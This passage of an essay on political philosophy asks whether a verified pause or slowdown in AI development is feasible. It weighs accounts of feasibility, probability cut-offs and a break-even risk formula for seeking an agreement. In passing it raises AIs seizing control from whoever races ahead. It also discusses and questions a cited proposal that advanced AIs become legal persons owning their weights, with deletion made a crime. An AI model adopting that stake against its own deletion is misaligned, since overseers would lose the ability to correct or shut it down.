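Lawford-Smith defended the conditional account by arguing that when we assume the agent tries, we ignore only the agent's own motives. Wiens thinks that even this ignores too much. In his best example, well-meaning agents may be too afraid to take part when the stakes are high and nobody can be sure that others will cooperate. Wiens thinks this happened when international economic cooperation broke down between the world wars. It could also happen to two governments that both wanted to slow AI but each feared that the other would carry on in secret. If we assume that both governments try, we ignore this fear, which may be the main obstacle.

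Wiens also objects to using hard constraints to exclude outcomes and soft constraints only to rank them. Soft constraints can change, but only so far. The money and institutional capacity we could ever assemble are limited, even if we can't tell where the limit is, and an outcome beyond that limit is as unreachable as one that breaks a law of physics.

Finally, he argues that people ordinarily use "infeasible" in this broader way. In 2012 Goodluck Jonathan, then president of Nigeria, said that an African free trade area was not feasible by 2017 because conditions on the continent would prevent it from running smoothly. Jonathan clearly did not mean that free trade would violate a law of nature.

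Another of Wiens's examples is less convincing. Prodipto Ghosh, a former Indian civil servant, said it was not feasible for India to go beyond voluntary cuts in emissions, because its growth would suffer. Wiens counts India's reluctance to sacrifice growth as a constraint on feasibility. But the working paper observes that such a commitment can narrow what we think we can attain without changing what we can attain. India could presumably have cut emissions further and grown more slowly. The claim that the United States cannot pause AI because it would lose its lead over China has the same weakness.

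### Strictness against participation

We can draw a frontier of this kind for an agreement to restrain AI, with strictness on one axis and the number of participating states on the other. The scarce resource is political will. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coalition led by the United States and China has 120 units of it. For each state that joins, the coalition must use some units to overcome domestic opposition to the limits and others to get the state to accept inspectors.

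| Strictness of the agreement | Will needed per state (opposition + inspection) | Most states now | Most states if inspection costs half as much | Most states if political will doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of large training runs | 2 + 0 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Cap on the size of training runs | 4 + 4 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| Joint control of AI chips | 5 + 10 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Complete halt | 10 + 20 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

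The numbers under "Most states now" mark the present frontier. A cap among ten states lies inside it, since it uses 80 of the 120 available units. Joint control of chips among twelve states lies outside it, because it would take 180. The coalition could get twelve states to accept a cap, or eight to accept joint control, but it can't get twelve to accept joint control. So showing that many states would sign something, and that a few would accept strict limits, doesn't show that many would accept strict limits.

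A cheaper inspection method, perhaps a device that reveals what a chip has been doing without exposing company secrets, would move the frontier outward for every agreement that needs inspectors, but not for agreements that rely on simple reporting. A frightening accident might double the coalition's political will, moving the whole frontier outward, or it could move the frontier inward if the governments blamed each other for it.

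Suppose the coalition could develop the less demanding inspection method itself, without waiting for an invention or an accident, by using 20 of its 120 units of will on a joint research programme. The remaining 100 units could then bring ten states into joint control of chips, whereas all 120 now bring in only eight. An agreement among ten states is therefore beyond the coalition's present stock but within one it could attain, so it passes Wiens's test today. Wiens argues that if we could reach a goal through a long series of steps, the goal already meets his condition, so it makes little sense to speak of making it feasible.

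On this view, the ten-state agreement would have been feasible even before a new inspection method was found. The method would change only where negotiators can draw the frontier, given what they know. Hamlin allows for this by distinguishing what is feasible in fact from what is feasible relative to current knowledge. In 1900, for example, space flight was feasible only in fact. Given a late enough deadline, even a halt among eight states passes Wiens's test if the accident that would double political will happens in some possible future. To show that the halt is infeasible, a critic would have to rule out every such route.

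The frontier does not show which agreement is best. Four states that held nearly all the advanced chips might reduce the risk more by halting than sixty states would by filing reports. Wiens keeps moral judgements out of feasibility so that we can see whether an objection to a proposal relies on what we can do or on what we should want.

### Measuring political will

Nobody can measure 120 units of political will, and Wiens says he uses such units only to make the explanation easier. Hamlin denies that people have some mysterious "quantity of motivation" to divide among their tasks. He thinks motivation runs short because acting on it takes time and effort. We can measure some of these limits, such as how many days a parliament sits and how many negotiators a foreign ministry has.

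But political will differs from steel in ways that the example leaves out. Using it can increase the supply, as when a modest agreement works well and governments become keener on a stricter one. It is also hard to pool. Support in the US Senate can't get an agreement ratified in Beijing, although Washington could offer trade concessions to make China more willing. The example gives the coalition a single stock of political will, which assumes that one country's resources can be converted into another's willingness without loss.

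Southwood raises a more basic problem. Wiens defines motivational resources by people's capacity to be motivated. To know what motivational resources a government has, we would therefore need to know what it could bring itself to do, which is close to the question the theory was meant to answer.

Wiens doubts that anyone can estimate the frontier with confidence beyond the medium term, because there are too many variables and their effects compound, though estimating it for limited reforms over a short period may be manageable. He directs this point at philosophers who choose a perfect society as the target for reform without knowing whether we could reach it. Aiming at an unreachable ideal may not even bring us close to the best feasible outcome. He cites the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, who showed in 1956 that when we can't meet one condition of an ideal, the best available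 option may not meet the other conditions either. For example, a halt that leaves out one major AI developer could be worse than a looser agreement that includes it. Supporters of a global halt therefore can't assume that every step towards one is an improvement. Uncertainty about the frontier also means their critics can't be confident that an agreement by 2040 is infeasible.

### Whether a government can plead a lack of will

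If political will is a resource, a government might excuse itself by saying that it has none. Wiens limits this excuse, because his motivational constraints exclude only what people cannot be motivated to do. They leave open many things that people could be motivated to do but will not do.

It is hard to tell whether people are unable to do something or just unwilling. Wiens (2015), in *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice*, suggests looking at what happens when they try repeatedly in good faith. In one example, Danny gives up on writing a book after a week because he can't be bothered, while Claudia keeps starting books over several years but is stopped every time by despair and a lack of confidence. Wiens concludes that Claudia is unable to write a book, whereas Danny may well be able to. By this standard, a government that has never seriously sought an agreement on AI cannot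 claim to be incapable of reaching one.

The standard may still excuse too much. Estlund (2015), in *Reply to Wiens*, imagines an investor, Janna, who rightly believes she must keep her money out of apartheid South Africa. She can afford to, and she does so for a long time, forgoing tens of thousands of dollars. Eventually she gives in, and the same thing happens whenever she tries again. Her efforts are sincere, so Wiens's test implies she is unable to stay out and therefore has no duty to. Estlund finds this implausible, and it seems that Janna just came to want the money more. Similarly, if a government made a real effort to keep to a pause for two years, then ended it because the lost profits had become too tempting, we would hardly say it had been unable to continue.

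### Costs and odds

For Wiens, an outcome is feasible if some policy open to us gives it any chance at all. The size of that chance matters when we choose a policy, but it does not affect whether the outcome is feasible. In the example, joint control of chips among eight states lies on the frontier whether its chance of success is 90 per cent or 1 per cent.

Ranking outcomes by strain still leaves out the probability of success. At a roulette table, a bet on black has a 47.4 per cent chance of doubling your money, and a bet on a dozen numbers has a 31.6 per cent chance of tripling it. Lawford-Smith's formula implies that doubling your money is more feasible than tripling it. The working paper replies that feasibility isn't at issue, because you have no influence over where the ball lands. Wiens traces the disagreement to different ideas of why feasibility matters. The conditional account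 measures the risk that an attempt will fail, while his ranking measures how much success would strain our resources. He thinks we need to know both, and advises against combining them in one number, since we may want to accept more strain for a lower risk.

This makes Wiens's account a poor basis for the necessity claim, even though it takes unwillingness more seriously than the conditional account does. The AI Futures Project gives something like *Plan A* a 5 to 20 per cent chance. Anyone who accepts that forecast accepts that the plan could happen, and so that it passes Wiens's test. A defender of the race would have to show that no attainable combination of money, institutions and will could ever produce such an agreement, or name some further requirement that the agreement fails to meet.

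Carey does not object to the frontier itself, but denies that it or any other single account covers everything we use feasibility for. Carey thinks Wiens's account helps us survey the options our resources allow and compare a proposal with similar ones that have succeeded elsewhere, but is unsuited to allocating blame. If we include a government's reluctance among the constraints when we draw the frontier, we learn what obstacles campaigners face, but not whether the government has behaved badly.

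The best reply is that we can redraw the frontier for different purposes. The working paper lets us choose which constraints to count, so we can ask what is technologically or economically feasible while ignoring motives. To judge a government, we could leave out its own reluctance and count everyone else's, much as Lawford-Smith does. Wiens grants that different purposes may call for different notions of feasibility. Prediction is harder to accommodate, because Carey thinks that people choosing a political strategy need to know its actual chance of success. Testing only whether that chance is above zero can't tell them how high it is, whichever constraints we count.

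## The view that unlikely alternatives can be set aside

Wiens's test rules out only outcomes that no attainable resources could produce, so an agreement with a 5 per cent chance passes it. To set such an agreement aside, a defender of risky AI needs a minimum probability above zero. We all use such cut-offs. Carey gives the example that nobody planning a political campaign considers funding it by winning the lottery, and accepts that a plan can be possible but too unlikely to be worth deliberating about.

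### Feasible as worth deliberating about

The best philosophical support for a cut-off is Southwood's *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness* (2022). Competent speakers use the word "feasible" in so many ways that Southwood doubts our intuitions about it can show which account of feasibility is right. Southwood thinks we should instead ask what we use judgements of feasibility for, and answers that we use them to decide which options to consider before we choose among them.

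Suppose you are recovering from a surfing accident and wondering whether to surf again. The fun of surfing is a reason to do it, and the danger is a reason not to. Being able to surf again isn't a reason either way. It only means that you have a decision to make. If your injuries ruled surfing out, you would have nothing to decide, and even deciding not to surf would be out of place.

Southwood compares this with the jurisdiction of a state. Australia cannot make a valid law requiring skateboarders in New Zealand to wear helmets, even if wearing them is sensible. Similarly, infeasible actions lie outside our jurisdiction as deliberators. We deliberate to settle what we will do by making a decision, so an action is outside our jurisdiction if something insurmountable stops us from doing it, deciding to do it, or making our decision effective.

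The last of these conditions sets a cut-off, since an action is feasible only if the decision to do it would succeed in a high enough proportion of the cases in which we might make it. Someone who decides to hit the bullseye 100 times in a row while blindfolded might conceivably manage it, but the decision would not have settled the outcome, because the same decision would nearly always end in failure.

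Scarce attention is also a practical reason for a cut-off. If a government office has ten analysts and 200 proposals for governing AI, and each proposal takes one analyst a month to examine, the office needs 20 months to examine them all. By then AI companies will have released several more generations of models. The office therefore has to discard most of the proposals after a quick look, and their chance of success is an obvious criterion to use.

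The defender can add a moral argument. Brennan and Southwood hold that we ought to do something only if it is feasible, and that it is feasible only if it has a reasonable chance of success. It follows that nobody has a duty to achieve something they would probably fail to achieve. A government with a 10 per cent chance of securing an agreement on AI would have no duty to secure one, and the defender could call the agreement infeasible, as the necessity claim requires.

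This argument leaves open whether the government has a duty to try. A mountain rescue team with a 10 per cent chance of finding a lost climber alive may have no duty to find the climber, but it clearly has a duty to search. Carey likewise notes that we may be obliged to attempt something very unlikely.

Southwood does not build on the moral principle either. The principle cannot explain why deliberating about the infeasible is a mistake, since we can sensibly deliberate about things we have no duty to do, such as giving all our money to Oxfam. Some philosophers also reject it. If you borrow a friend's prized possession and burn it, you can't return it, but perhaps you still ought to.

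In *Does "Ought" Imply "Feasible"?* (2016), Southwood imagines Pecunia, a materialistic country where most of the middle class cannot bring themselves to work as hard for less money, so even a modest redistribution to the poor is infeasible. Southwood explains people's mixed feelings about whether "ought" implies "feasible" by separating the "ought" we use in deliberation from the "ought" we use in criticism. We could then criticise the Pecunians for not redistributing, even if redistribution was never a real option for them.

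### What the account excludes

Applied to AI, the account rules out fewer alternatives than a defender of the race would like. Southwood will almost certainly never read the complete works of Alain Robbe-Grillet, because he has heard that they are insufferably dull. Reading them is still feasible, because he could settle the matter by deciding to do it. In the same way, a government that will almost certainly never propose a pause can still deliberate about proposing one.

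The account helps the defender more when the agent is a pair of rival states. Southwood argues that two parties who disagree intractably have no prospect of deciding together, so the joint action is not worth their deliberating about. Southwood's example is an agreement between the United States and China about the South China Sea, and an agreement about AI might be another.

However, a refusal so far is weak evidence that the disagreement is intractable, particularly if nobody has made a serious offer. Even if it is intractable, each government can still decide by itself to make an offer, fund research on inspection or slow down its own companies.

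### Two arguments for setting a pause aside

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, considers a freeze on superintelligence and quickly moves on. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A freeze is the safest choice only if it is permanent and universal.
2. Nobody can reliably enforce such a freeze among rival states that have no authority above them.
3. There is "virtually no chance" that states and companies will adopt one voluntarily.
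4. We should set aside any policy that has virtually no chance.
5. So we should choose among the other policies.

Sekatskaya does not state the fourth premise, but the conclusion depends on it. The main evidence for the third premise is that no pause followed the open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Industry leaders have since proposed slowing down when safety testing falls behind, but not a complete freeze. Military and political leaders reason that if they don't build the technology first, their adversaries will.

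Premise 1 leaves out many alternatives. One is a verified slowdown like *Plan A*, which would be neither permanent nor a guarantee of safety but could still be much less risky than a race. The 2023 letter is also limited evidence about treaties, because it asked laboratories to stop voluntarily. Anthropic announced its own short delay two weeks after the date on Sekatskaya's paper.

A more awkward problem is that premise 4 threatens the policy Sekatskaya prefers, a "Synthetic Social Contract" between humans and AIs. Under this contract, advanced AIs would become legal persons. Deleting one would be a crime, and each would own the computers it needs and its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves). Sekatskaya expects the companies that own AI systems to object, and replies that slave-owners also called people their property. That may be a good reply about what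 AIs are owed, but it gives no reason to expect parliaments to pass the necessary laws.

Sekatskaya could answer that the contract benefits everyone who signs it, while a freeze requires each state to give up an advantage, and that the contract could grow gradually as trust increased. Those are reasons to think its probability is more than negligible. But restraint could grow gradually too, and its advocates should have the same opportunity to explain how it could come about.

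A forum post called *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* reaches a similar conclusion from game theory:

1. Rivals keep cooperating only if they expect the game to continue, and the race for superintelligence ends once someone gets too far ahead to catch.
2. Nobody can verify a pause, because forbidden research can look like ordinary or safety research until it succeeds.
3. Since nobody can estimate the chance that a rival is cheating, each actor should choose the option with the smallest possible regret.
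4. An actor that pauses risks permanent subordination to a rival that cheated, while an actor that cheats risks only sanctions or military strikes.
5. So pausing is a "dominated" strategy, which no rational, self-preserving actor can choose.

This argument compares pausing with racing and finds pausing worse, so it differs from a cut-off. In Southwood's terms, pausing is on the list of options but loses, so calling it "impossible" is misleading. "Dominated" is also too strong, because in game theory a dominated strategy is one that some other strategy beats whatever the rivals do. Here pausing would do better than cheating whenever the cheat would have been caught, so the premises show at most that pausing has the larger worst-case regret.

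Premise 4 also assumes that the first to build superintelligence would control it. A commenter on the post points out that the AIs might take control instead, and the cheat would lose along with everyone else. The worst result of cheating would then be extinction, which is hardly a lesser harm than subordination. The author agrees that being first would then be a gamble, but replies that nobody could verify a pause anyway and that a pause would favour the most reckless developers. We can test these claims about inspection and incentives only if we keep the pause under consideration.

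### One sentence with four uses

Carey agrees with Southwood that we use feasibility to decide what to deliberate about, but denies that this is its only use. Carey builds on the work of Eva Erman and Niklas Möller, who hold that a political principle must suit its purpose. A principle for guiding one family today may therefore have to respect different limits from one for guiding the world over the long run.

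In *The Concept of Feasibility*, Guillery gives the example of a small party that wants participatory democracy. If the party is deciding whether to seek a parliamentary majority now, it should probably take the existing parties and the voters' present opinions as given. But it should not take those opinions as given if it is deciding whether to campaign to change them. Participatory democracy may therefore be infeasible for the purposes of the first decision but feasible for the second.

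Carey lists four uses of feasibility claims: selecting options, predicting, assigning blame and comparing a proposal with precedents. Suppose someone says that a pause in AI development is infeasible, meaning it as a prediction, and the prediction is a good one because the chance of a pause in the next ten years is only 5 per cent. An investor in a chip manufacturer needs this figure, but does not need to know whether the obstacle is technical difficulty or lack of will.

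An American official might repeat the sentence to keep a pause off a meeting's agenda. The official needs to know what the government could bring about if it decided to. They can't learn this from the forecast, because it already includes the chance that officials will keep the pause off their agendas.

Ten years later there has been no pause, an AI has caused a disaster, and the official pleads that a pause was never feasible. Carey calls this kind of inquiry a "moral autopsy". The forecast was right, but it doesn't excuse the official, whose own refusal helped make it come true.

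Southwood denies that feasibility has any role in blame, because we blame people for failing to do things they carelessly or deliberately made infeasible. Carey replies that we blame them because the action was feasible earlier. Neither view helps the official. Suppose Washington postponed talks until the world had too many hidden data centres for inspectors to find. A pause might then be truly infeasible, but both philosophers could blame Washington for the delay.

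In the fourth use, calling a proposal feasible means that it is similar enough to something that has worked elsewhere. Biologists held a voluntary moratorium on some genetic research in 1974, and rival states have signed arms control treaties. Neither is a close match for a pause in AI, since the biologists did not have trillions of dollars at stake and missiles are easier to count than training runs. But a critic has to examine those differences to show that the precedents are poor. A low forecast doesn't show that they are, because a proposal with excellent precedents can still be unlikely if nobody is interested in it.

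A prediction can do harm even when we use it as a guide for planning. Carey warns that if we always avoid what looks unlikely, we may settle for less than we could have had and make the better outcome harder to reach later. A government that plans only for a race will approve more data centres and create more companies and investors that stand to lose from a pause.

Southwood could reply that we must put an option on the list before we can do anything else with it. Carey grants that this may be so, but points out that feasibility can still matter afterwards. For instance, if two agreements would reduce the risk equally, the more feasible one is the better choice. Carey seems right about this, although it makes little difference to the necessity claim. The Robbe-Grillet example shows that, even on Southwood's view, predicting that an option is unlikely is not enough to remove it from the list.

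A more radical pluralist would stop using the word "feasible" altogether. Southwood rejects this proposal, but it is a useful test for arguments about AI. Without the word, one critic would have to say "a pause would lose us our lead", another "inspectors could not find a hidden data centre", and a third "Beijing would refuse". These claims are about a pause's disadvantages, technology and another government, respectively, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

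### Where to draw the line

A defender who accepts all this and applies the cut-off to the chance of success if the agent tries still has to say where the cut-off lies. Philosophers' suggestions range from any chance above zero (Lawford-Smith) to 50 per cent (Stemplowska). On Southwood's account, the threshold is whatever makes an action fit for deliberation, which avoids an arbitrary number but doesn't give a government anything to apply.

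Any cutoff will treat very similar options very differently. If the cutoff is 10 per cent, an agreement with an 11 per cent chance is fully considered and one with a 9 per cent chance is set aside, although no forecaster could distinguish between those chances.

The defender can fairly say that we need sharp cut-offs in other decisions. An employer with 500 applicants has to end the shortlist somewhere, even if the last candidate on it is hardly better than the first one left off. But the employer ranks applicants by how well they would do the job, while a cut-off based only on probability ignores how good the outcome would be.

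The line could instead fall as the stakes rise. Southwood allows for this, and it fits Chahboun's example of the jump that is reasonable only if the building is on fire. In a simple version, we examine an option whenever its chance of success multiplied by the benefit is greater than the cost of examining it. The line is then:

lowest chance worth examining = cost of examining the option / benefit if it succeeds

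If a study costs $10 million and success would be worth $1 billion, the study is worth its cost when the chance of success is above 1 per cent. If success would be worth $1 trillion, that threshold falls to 0.001 per cent. Preventing a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation would be worth far more than $1 trillion, so an agreement with a 5 per cent chance of preventing one would easily be worth studying, though not necessarily adopting.

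Southwood's account loses some of its appeal if the cut-off depends on the stakes. The account is supposed to let a progressive and a conservative agree that an immigration policy is worth deliberating about, even if they will never agree on whether to adopt it. With a cut-off that depends on the stakes, they first have to agree on what is at stake. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 per cent will want to examine long shots that someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent would dismiss. A defender who has to estimate the stakes before excluding a pause has also begun comparing risks, which the cut-off was meant to avoid.

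The defender may object that a threshold this low lets in every far-fetched plan to save the world. Very small chances do cause problems for any view that multiplies them by very large benefits. But we can exclude many hopeless plans without a numerical threshold, because they would succeed only by a fluke. Guillery requires that success come from the agent's competence and that the agent would also have succeeded if things had gone slightly differently.

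Guillery imagines a snooker player who makes a tricky shot about one time in eight. The shot is infeasible in a single attempt, but feasible given about eight. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − (7/8)^8, or about 66 per cent. Negotiators often get several attempts too, although a failed round can make the next less likely to succeed, and the AI race might end before they have had eight.

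Mistakes on the two sides of the line also have different consequences. A government that studies a hopeless treaty wastes some time but probably discovers its mistake, whereas one that wrongly rules out a promising treaty stops looking and is unlikely to correct the error. Southwood notes that a mistaken judgement of infeasibility discourages the scrutiny that could expose it. For Southwood, whether an action is worth deliberating about depends on the facts, not on what we believe. If rescuers have good evidence that trapped miners are dead but the miners are alive, saving them may still be feasible, even though the rescuers won't think about how to do it.

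### Ten agreements at 5 per cent each

A cut-off also gives different results depending on how finely we divide the options. In the earlier example, the American and Chinese governments had a 50 per cent chance of reaching an agreement if both tried. Suppose they could reach any one of ten agreements, which differ in how much training they allow, who inspects the data centres and how long the limits last. Each has a 5 per cent chance. A cut-off of 10 per cent would rule out all ten, even though the governments have a 50 per cent chance of reaching one of them.

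People can do this unintentionally in real arguments. The permanent, universal and voluntary freeze that Sekatskaya considers is one narrow form of restraint, and we can't infer much about other forms from its poor prospects.

Southwood recognises that we can describe options broadly or narrowly. When people say that the US Republican Party could not adopt radical gun control, they usually mean that it could not do so in a way that fits its values and would not ruin its chances at elections. The party could adopt the policy if it ignored both constraints. Southwood says that an action, described broadly, counts as feasible if there is some feasible way of doing it.

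Under this rule, the ten agreements would still be set aside, because none of them is likely enough by itself to meet the threshold. But negotiating would lead to an agreement half the time, far more often than the blindfolded darts player would succeed. We should therefore add up the chances of the different versions before comparing the total with the threshold.

The defender has a good reply, which is that we can't always add them up. It depends on how the versions are related:

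| How the ten agreements are related | Chance of concluding at least one |
|---|---|
| One set of talks could end in any one of them | 50% |
| Each needs its own attempt, and the attempts are independent | 40% |
| Each needs its own attempt, and all succeed or fail together | 5% |
| Each needs its own attempt, and there is time for only one | 5% |

The attempts to reach agreements might succeed or fail together if they all depended on whether Beijing would admit foreign inspectors. An advocate who proposed ten such agreements would then effectively have only one chance. But before dismissing the whole list, the critic has to show that the agreements share an obstacle like this, or that the governments could try for only one.

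The defender can also point out that some of the ten agreements may be too weak to make AI much safer. If six are too weak, the talks have a 20 per cent chance of producing one that matters, which is still above the cut-off. If nine are too weak, the chance is 5 per cent. The critic has to study what the agreements would do to know how many are too weak, and the cut-off was supposed to make that study unnecessary.

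Dividing options could exclude the race as well. Its supporters hope that superintelligence will turn out safe, but that could happen through different companies and different methods of alignment, and each particular way may have less than a 10 per cent chance. This does not mean that the race cannot go well.

We can avoid most of these problems by listing only options that an agent can decide on now. Washington alone can't decide on the text of a treaty with Beijing, but it can decide to open talks with broad instructions. This fits Southwood's idea that we deliberate to settle what we do by deciding it. Since a government can almost certainly offer talks if it decides to, no feasibility cut-off excludes the offer. A critic can still argue that talks aren't worth holding, but would have to say what the talks might achieve.

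Scarce attention is still a good reason for a busy office to put some proposals aside, but it is a much weaker reason for someone about to impose a catastrophic risk on other people. A surgeon who proposes a deadly operation can't defend it by saying that a safer treatment had only a one-in-ten chance of working and that there was no time to look into it, unless the patient would have died in the meantime.

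## The view that odds and stakes must be weighed together

A surgeon who does look into the safer treatment, and confirms that it works one time in ten, may still be right to operate, depending on what happens if the treatment fails. If failure would only delay the operation by a week, the surgeon should try the treatment first. If the delay would probably kill the patient, the surgeon should operate at once. The treatment is equally likely to work in both cases, so the surgeon can't decide from the odds alone.

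People who reject a cut-off think that a low chance of success makes an alternative to risky AI less valuable, because we are less likely to get its benefits, but doesn't remove it from the comparison. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn describes briefly losing sight of this in a comment quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Hobbhahn at first thought *Plan A* was unrealistic because too many unlikely things had to go right for it to work, but then decided the better conclusion was that the problem is very hard and that this was the best plan anyone had.

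### The break-even rule

Suppose a government is deciding whether to seek a restraint agreement, and cares only about avoiding a catastrophe. It needs four numbers:

- p, the chance that an attempt succeeds
- R, the risk of catastrophe if the attempt succeeds
- F, the risk of catastrophe if the attempt fails
- N, the risk of catastrophe if nobody makes an attempt

If the government tries, the total risk is pR + (1 − p)F. If nobody tries, it is N. So trying lowers the risk when:

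pR + (1 − p)F < N

As long as failure is worse than success, we can rearrange this to get the lowest chance of success that makes an attempt worthwhile:

p > (F − N) / (F − R)

The top of the fraction is the risk that a failed attempt adds. The bottom is the difference between failing and succeeding.

We can set R at 15 per cent, roughly the chance of total catastrophe that Kokotajlo gives even if *Plan A* happens, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The values of N and F here are only illustrations. Suppose N is 50 per cent and a failed attempt makes things slightly worse, perhaps by letting a reckless rival catch up, so that F is 52 per cent. The break-even chance is then (52 − 50)/(52 − 15), or about 5.4 per cent. If failure does more damage and F is 60 per cent, the break-even chance rises to (60 − 50)/(60 − 15), or about 22 per cent. If failure does no damage, F equals N, the numerator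 is zero, and any positive chance of success is enough.

The next table gives the total risk of catastrophe if the government tries. Anything below 50 per cent is an improvement on not trying.

| Chance of success | Total risk if F = 50% | Total risk if F = 52% | Total risk if F = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48.3% | 50.2% | 57.8% |
| 10% | 46.5% | 48.3% | 55.5% |
| 20% | 43.0% | 44.6% | 51.0% |

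The harm done by failing can matter more than the odds of success. Starting from a 20 per cent chance of success and an F of 52 per cent, halving the chance of success adds 3.7 points to the total risk, while raising F to 60 per cent adds 6.4. To show that seeking an agreement is a mistake, a critic therefore needs to explain what would go wrong if the attempt failed, as well as showing that an agreement is only 10 per cent likely.

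The AI Futures Project forecasts a 5 to 20 per cent chance of something like *Plan A*. Almost all of that range is above the break-even point if F is 52 per cent, and all of it is below if F is 60 per cent. The forecast includes the chance that governments never try, so p is probably higher than the forecast. But when the American government applies the rule, p has to allow for the chance that China refuses to take part.

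### Pessimists, optimists and partial success

People who are very pessimistic about the present course have the least to lose from trying an alternative. A commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* puts the chance of extinction or a permanent loss of control at 98 per cent if the leading laboratories continue roughly as they have. The commenter recommends preparing mainly for the unlikely futures in which we get lucky, which card players call playing to your outs. Under the rule, this can be sensible, because if N is 98 per cent, a failed attempt can add at most two percentage points of risk. With R still at 15 per cent, the break-even chance of success is at most 2/85, or 2.4 per cent.

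For an optimist who puts N at 10 per cent and R at 5 per cent, the same two points of harm put F at 12 per cent, and an attempt needs a 2/7 chance of success, or about 29 per cent, to be worth making. An even more confident optimist might think that an agreement would leave the world no safer than it is now. R would then be at least as high as N, and no chance of success, however high, would justify an attempt unless a failed one did some good.

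A failed attempt could do some good. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doubts that *Plan A* would work as written, but thinks an attempt might produce evidence that persuaded world leaders to shut down the development of superintelligence altogether. If that made failure better than never trying, F would be lower than N, and the attempt would be worthwhile however unlikely the original plan was to succeed.

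Attempts can also partly succeed. Greenblatt, the chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says in the same collection that *Plan A* is fairly robust to incomplete or badly executed versions, and that verification and strong transparency would achieve a good deal on their own. We can add a middle outcome to the calculation. Suppose full success has a 5 per cent chance, which is slightly too low when F is 52 per cent. Now suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance of a weaker agreement that leaves the risk at 35 per cent. The total risk is:

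0.05 × 15 + 0.10 × 35 + 0.85 × 52 = 48.45%

The attempt is now worth making, even though the chance of getting the full agreement hasn't changed. A forecast for one ambitious plan can therefore make an attempt look worse than it is.

### Costs other than catastrophe

Governments care about more than catastrophe, and an agreement would delay the benefits of AI and use up money and political support. We can include these drawbacks by asking how much additional risk of catastrophe the government would accept to avoid them. If it would accept one percentage point, the attempt is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least that much. With F at 52 per cent, the break-even chance rises from 5.4 per cent to 3/37, or 8.1 per cent.

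Much of the disagreement about *Plan A* is over whether there is a large risk to weigh against these costs. The journalist Timothy Lee, quoted in the collection of reactions, finds the scenario implausible because he doesn't accept that superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. Suppose a sceptic puts N at 2 per cent. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and failure does no harm, even an agreement that removed all the risk would lower it by only 0.2 points on average. Someone with the earlier figures, an N of 50 per cent and an R of 15, would expect the same attempt to lower the risk by 3.5 points on average. A cost equivalent to one point of risk would therefore be too high for the sceptic but acceptable to the other person, even though they agree about the odds of success.

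Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, says he can't tell which of these worlds he lives in. A person who gives each view equal weight expects the attempt to lower the risk by 1.85 points, so someone unsure about the danger can still accept a substantial sacrifice to reduce it. Buterin suggests that the two sides agree in advance on a list of alarming events, such as an extremely severe pandemic or unemployment above 25 per cent, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occur. Sceptics could agree because they don't expect the events to happen and so would expect to give up little, while worried people could agree because they expect the events to bring the sceptics round.

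Such a promise is an attractive way to act before people agree about the stakes. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* replies that it's unclear who would make it and why we should expect them to keep it, since AI developers have already passed several supposed red lines with little hesitation.

### Necessity when no option is certain to work

The necessity claim left no room for comparisons like these, because it rested on the assumption that an alternative either serves the same end as the race or doesn't. Philosophers of self-defence have met the same problem. They usually hold that a defender may harm an attacker only if the harm is necessary, which on the simple account means the defender couldn't have averted the threat by doing less harm. If you can save your life by breaking an attacker's leg, you aren't permitted to kill the attacker instead.

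In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012), Lazar shows that the simple account fails when the options have different chances of success. Suppose a defender can either disarm an attacker, breaking the attacker's rib, or shoot the attacker dead. Disarming has a 0.5 chance of saving the defender's life and shooting has a 0.9 chance. The simple account requires disarming, because it could avert the threat with less harm. It would require the same if disarming had only a 0.1 chance, so it gives almost no weight to the defender's life.

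A natural repair is to consider only options with a sufficiently high chance of success. Lazar objects that any particular threshold would be arbitrary. Under another repair, the defender may choose the option with the best chance of success, provided that the harm is proportionate to the threat. But then, if disarming the attacker by breaking a rib had a 0.85 chance, the defender could kill the attacker instead to gain another 0.05. Requiring the defender to accept a "similar" chance creates a new threshold, which is open to the same kind of counterexample.

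Lazar concludes that we have to compare the options in pairs and ask whether the additional protection one gives justifies its additional harm. Suppose one option inflicts 10 units of harm and averts 10, while another inflicts 15 and averts 14. The second averts four more units but inflicts five more, so some of its harm is unnecessary. In the original example, we would ask whether raising the defender's chance of survival by 0.4 justifies killing the attacker instead of breaking their rib. It may well, since the attacker is the one threatening the defender's life.

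We can't discount harm to bystanders in this way, and Lazar gives it more weight than harm to attackers. Nearly everyone the AI race endangers is a bystander. Most don't work for an AI company or a rival government, and they haven't done anything that makes them liable to be put at risk.

On Lazar's account, a defender of the race would have to show, for each less risky alternative, that the race's better chance of success justifies the additional risk. Suppose that racing gives the United States a 70 per cent chance of keeping its lead over China, and that seeking an agreement gives it 60 per cent. In the table, with a 20 per cent chance of an agreement and an F of 52 per cent, the total risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent from racing and 44.6 per cent from seeking an agreement. The defender has to argue that a 10-point increase in the chance of keeping the lead justifies an extra 5.4 points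 of risk to everyone, including people in countries that would gain nothing from an American lead.

The account can also help the defender. A safer alternative with a small chance of success doesn't automatically make the race unnecessary, any more than a 0.1 chance of disarming an attacker automatically makes it wrong to shoot. If the race protected people from some other danger much better than an agreement would, its additional risk might be justified. Even then, racing would be permissible but not required, because several options can satisfy Lazar's test and a defender may choose one that is less harmful and less effective.

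Lazar judges necessity by the evidence available to a reasonable person in the defender's position. In one example, someone shoots an attacker without knowing that a hidden button under the desk would have raised an impenetrable barrier. The shooting counts as necessary because nobody could expect the defender to know about the button. A government that has never heard of a workable inspection method might have a similar excuse. That excuse would be much weaker if the government had declined to look for one because it assumed an agreement was impossible.

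### Greenblatt's plans A to E

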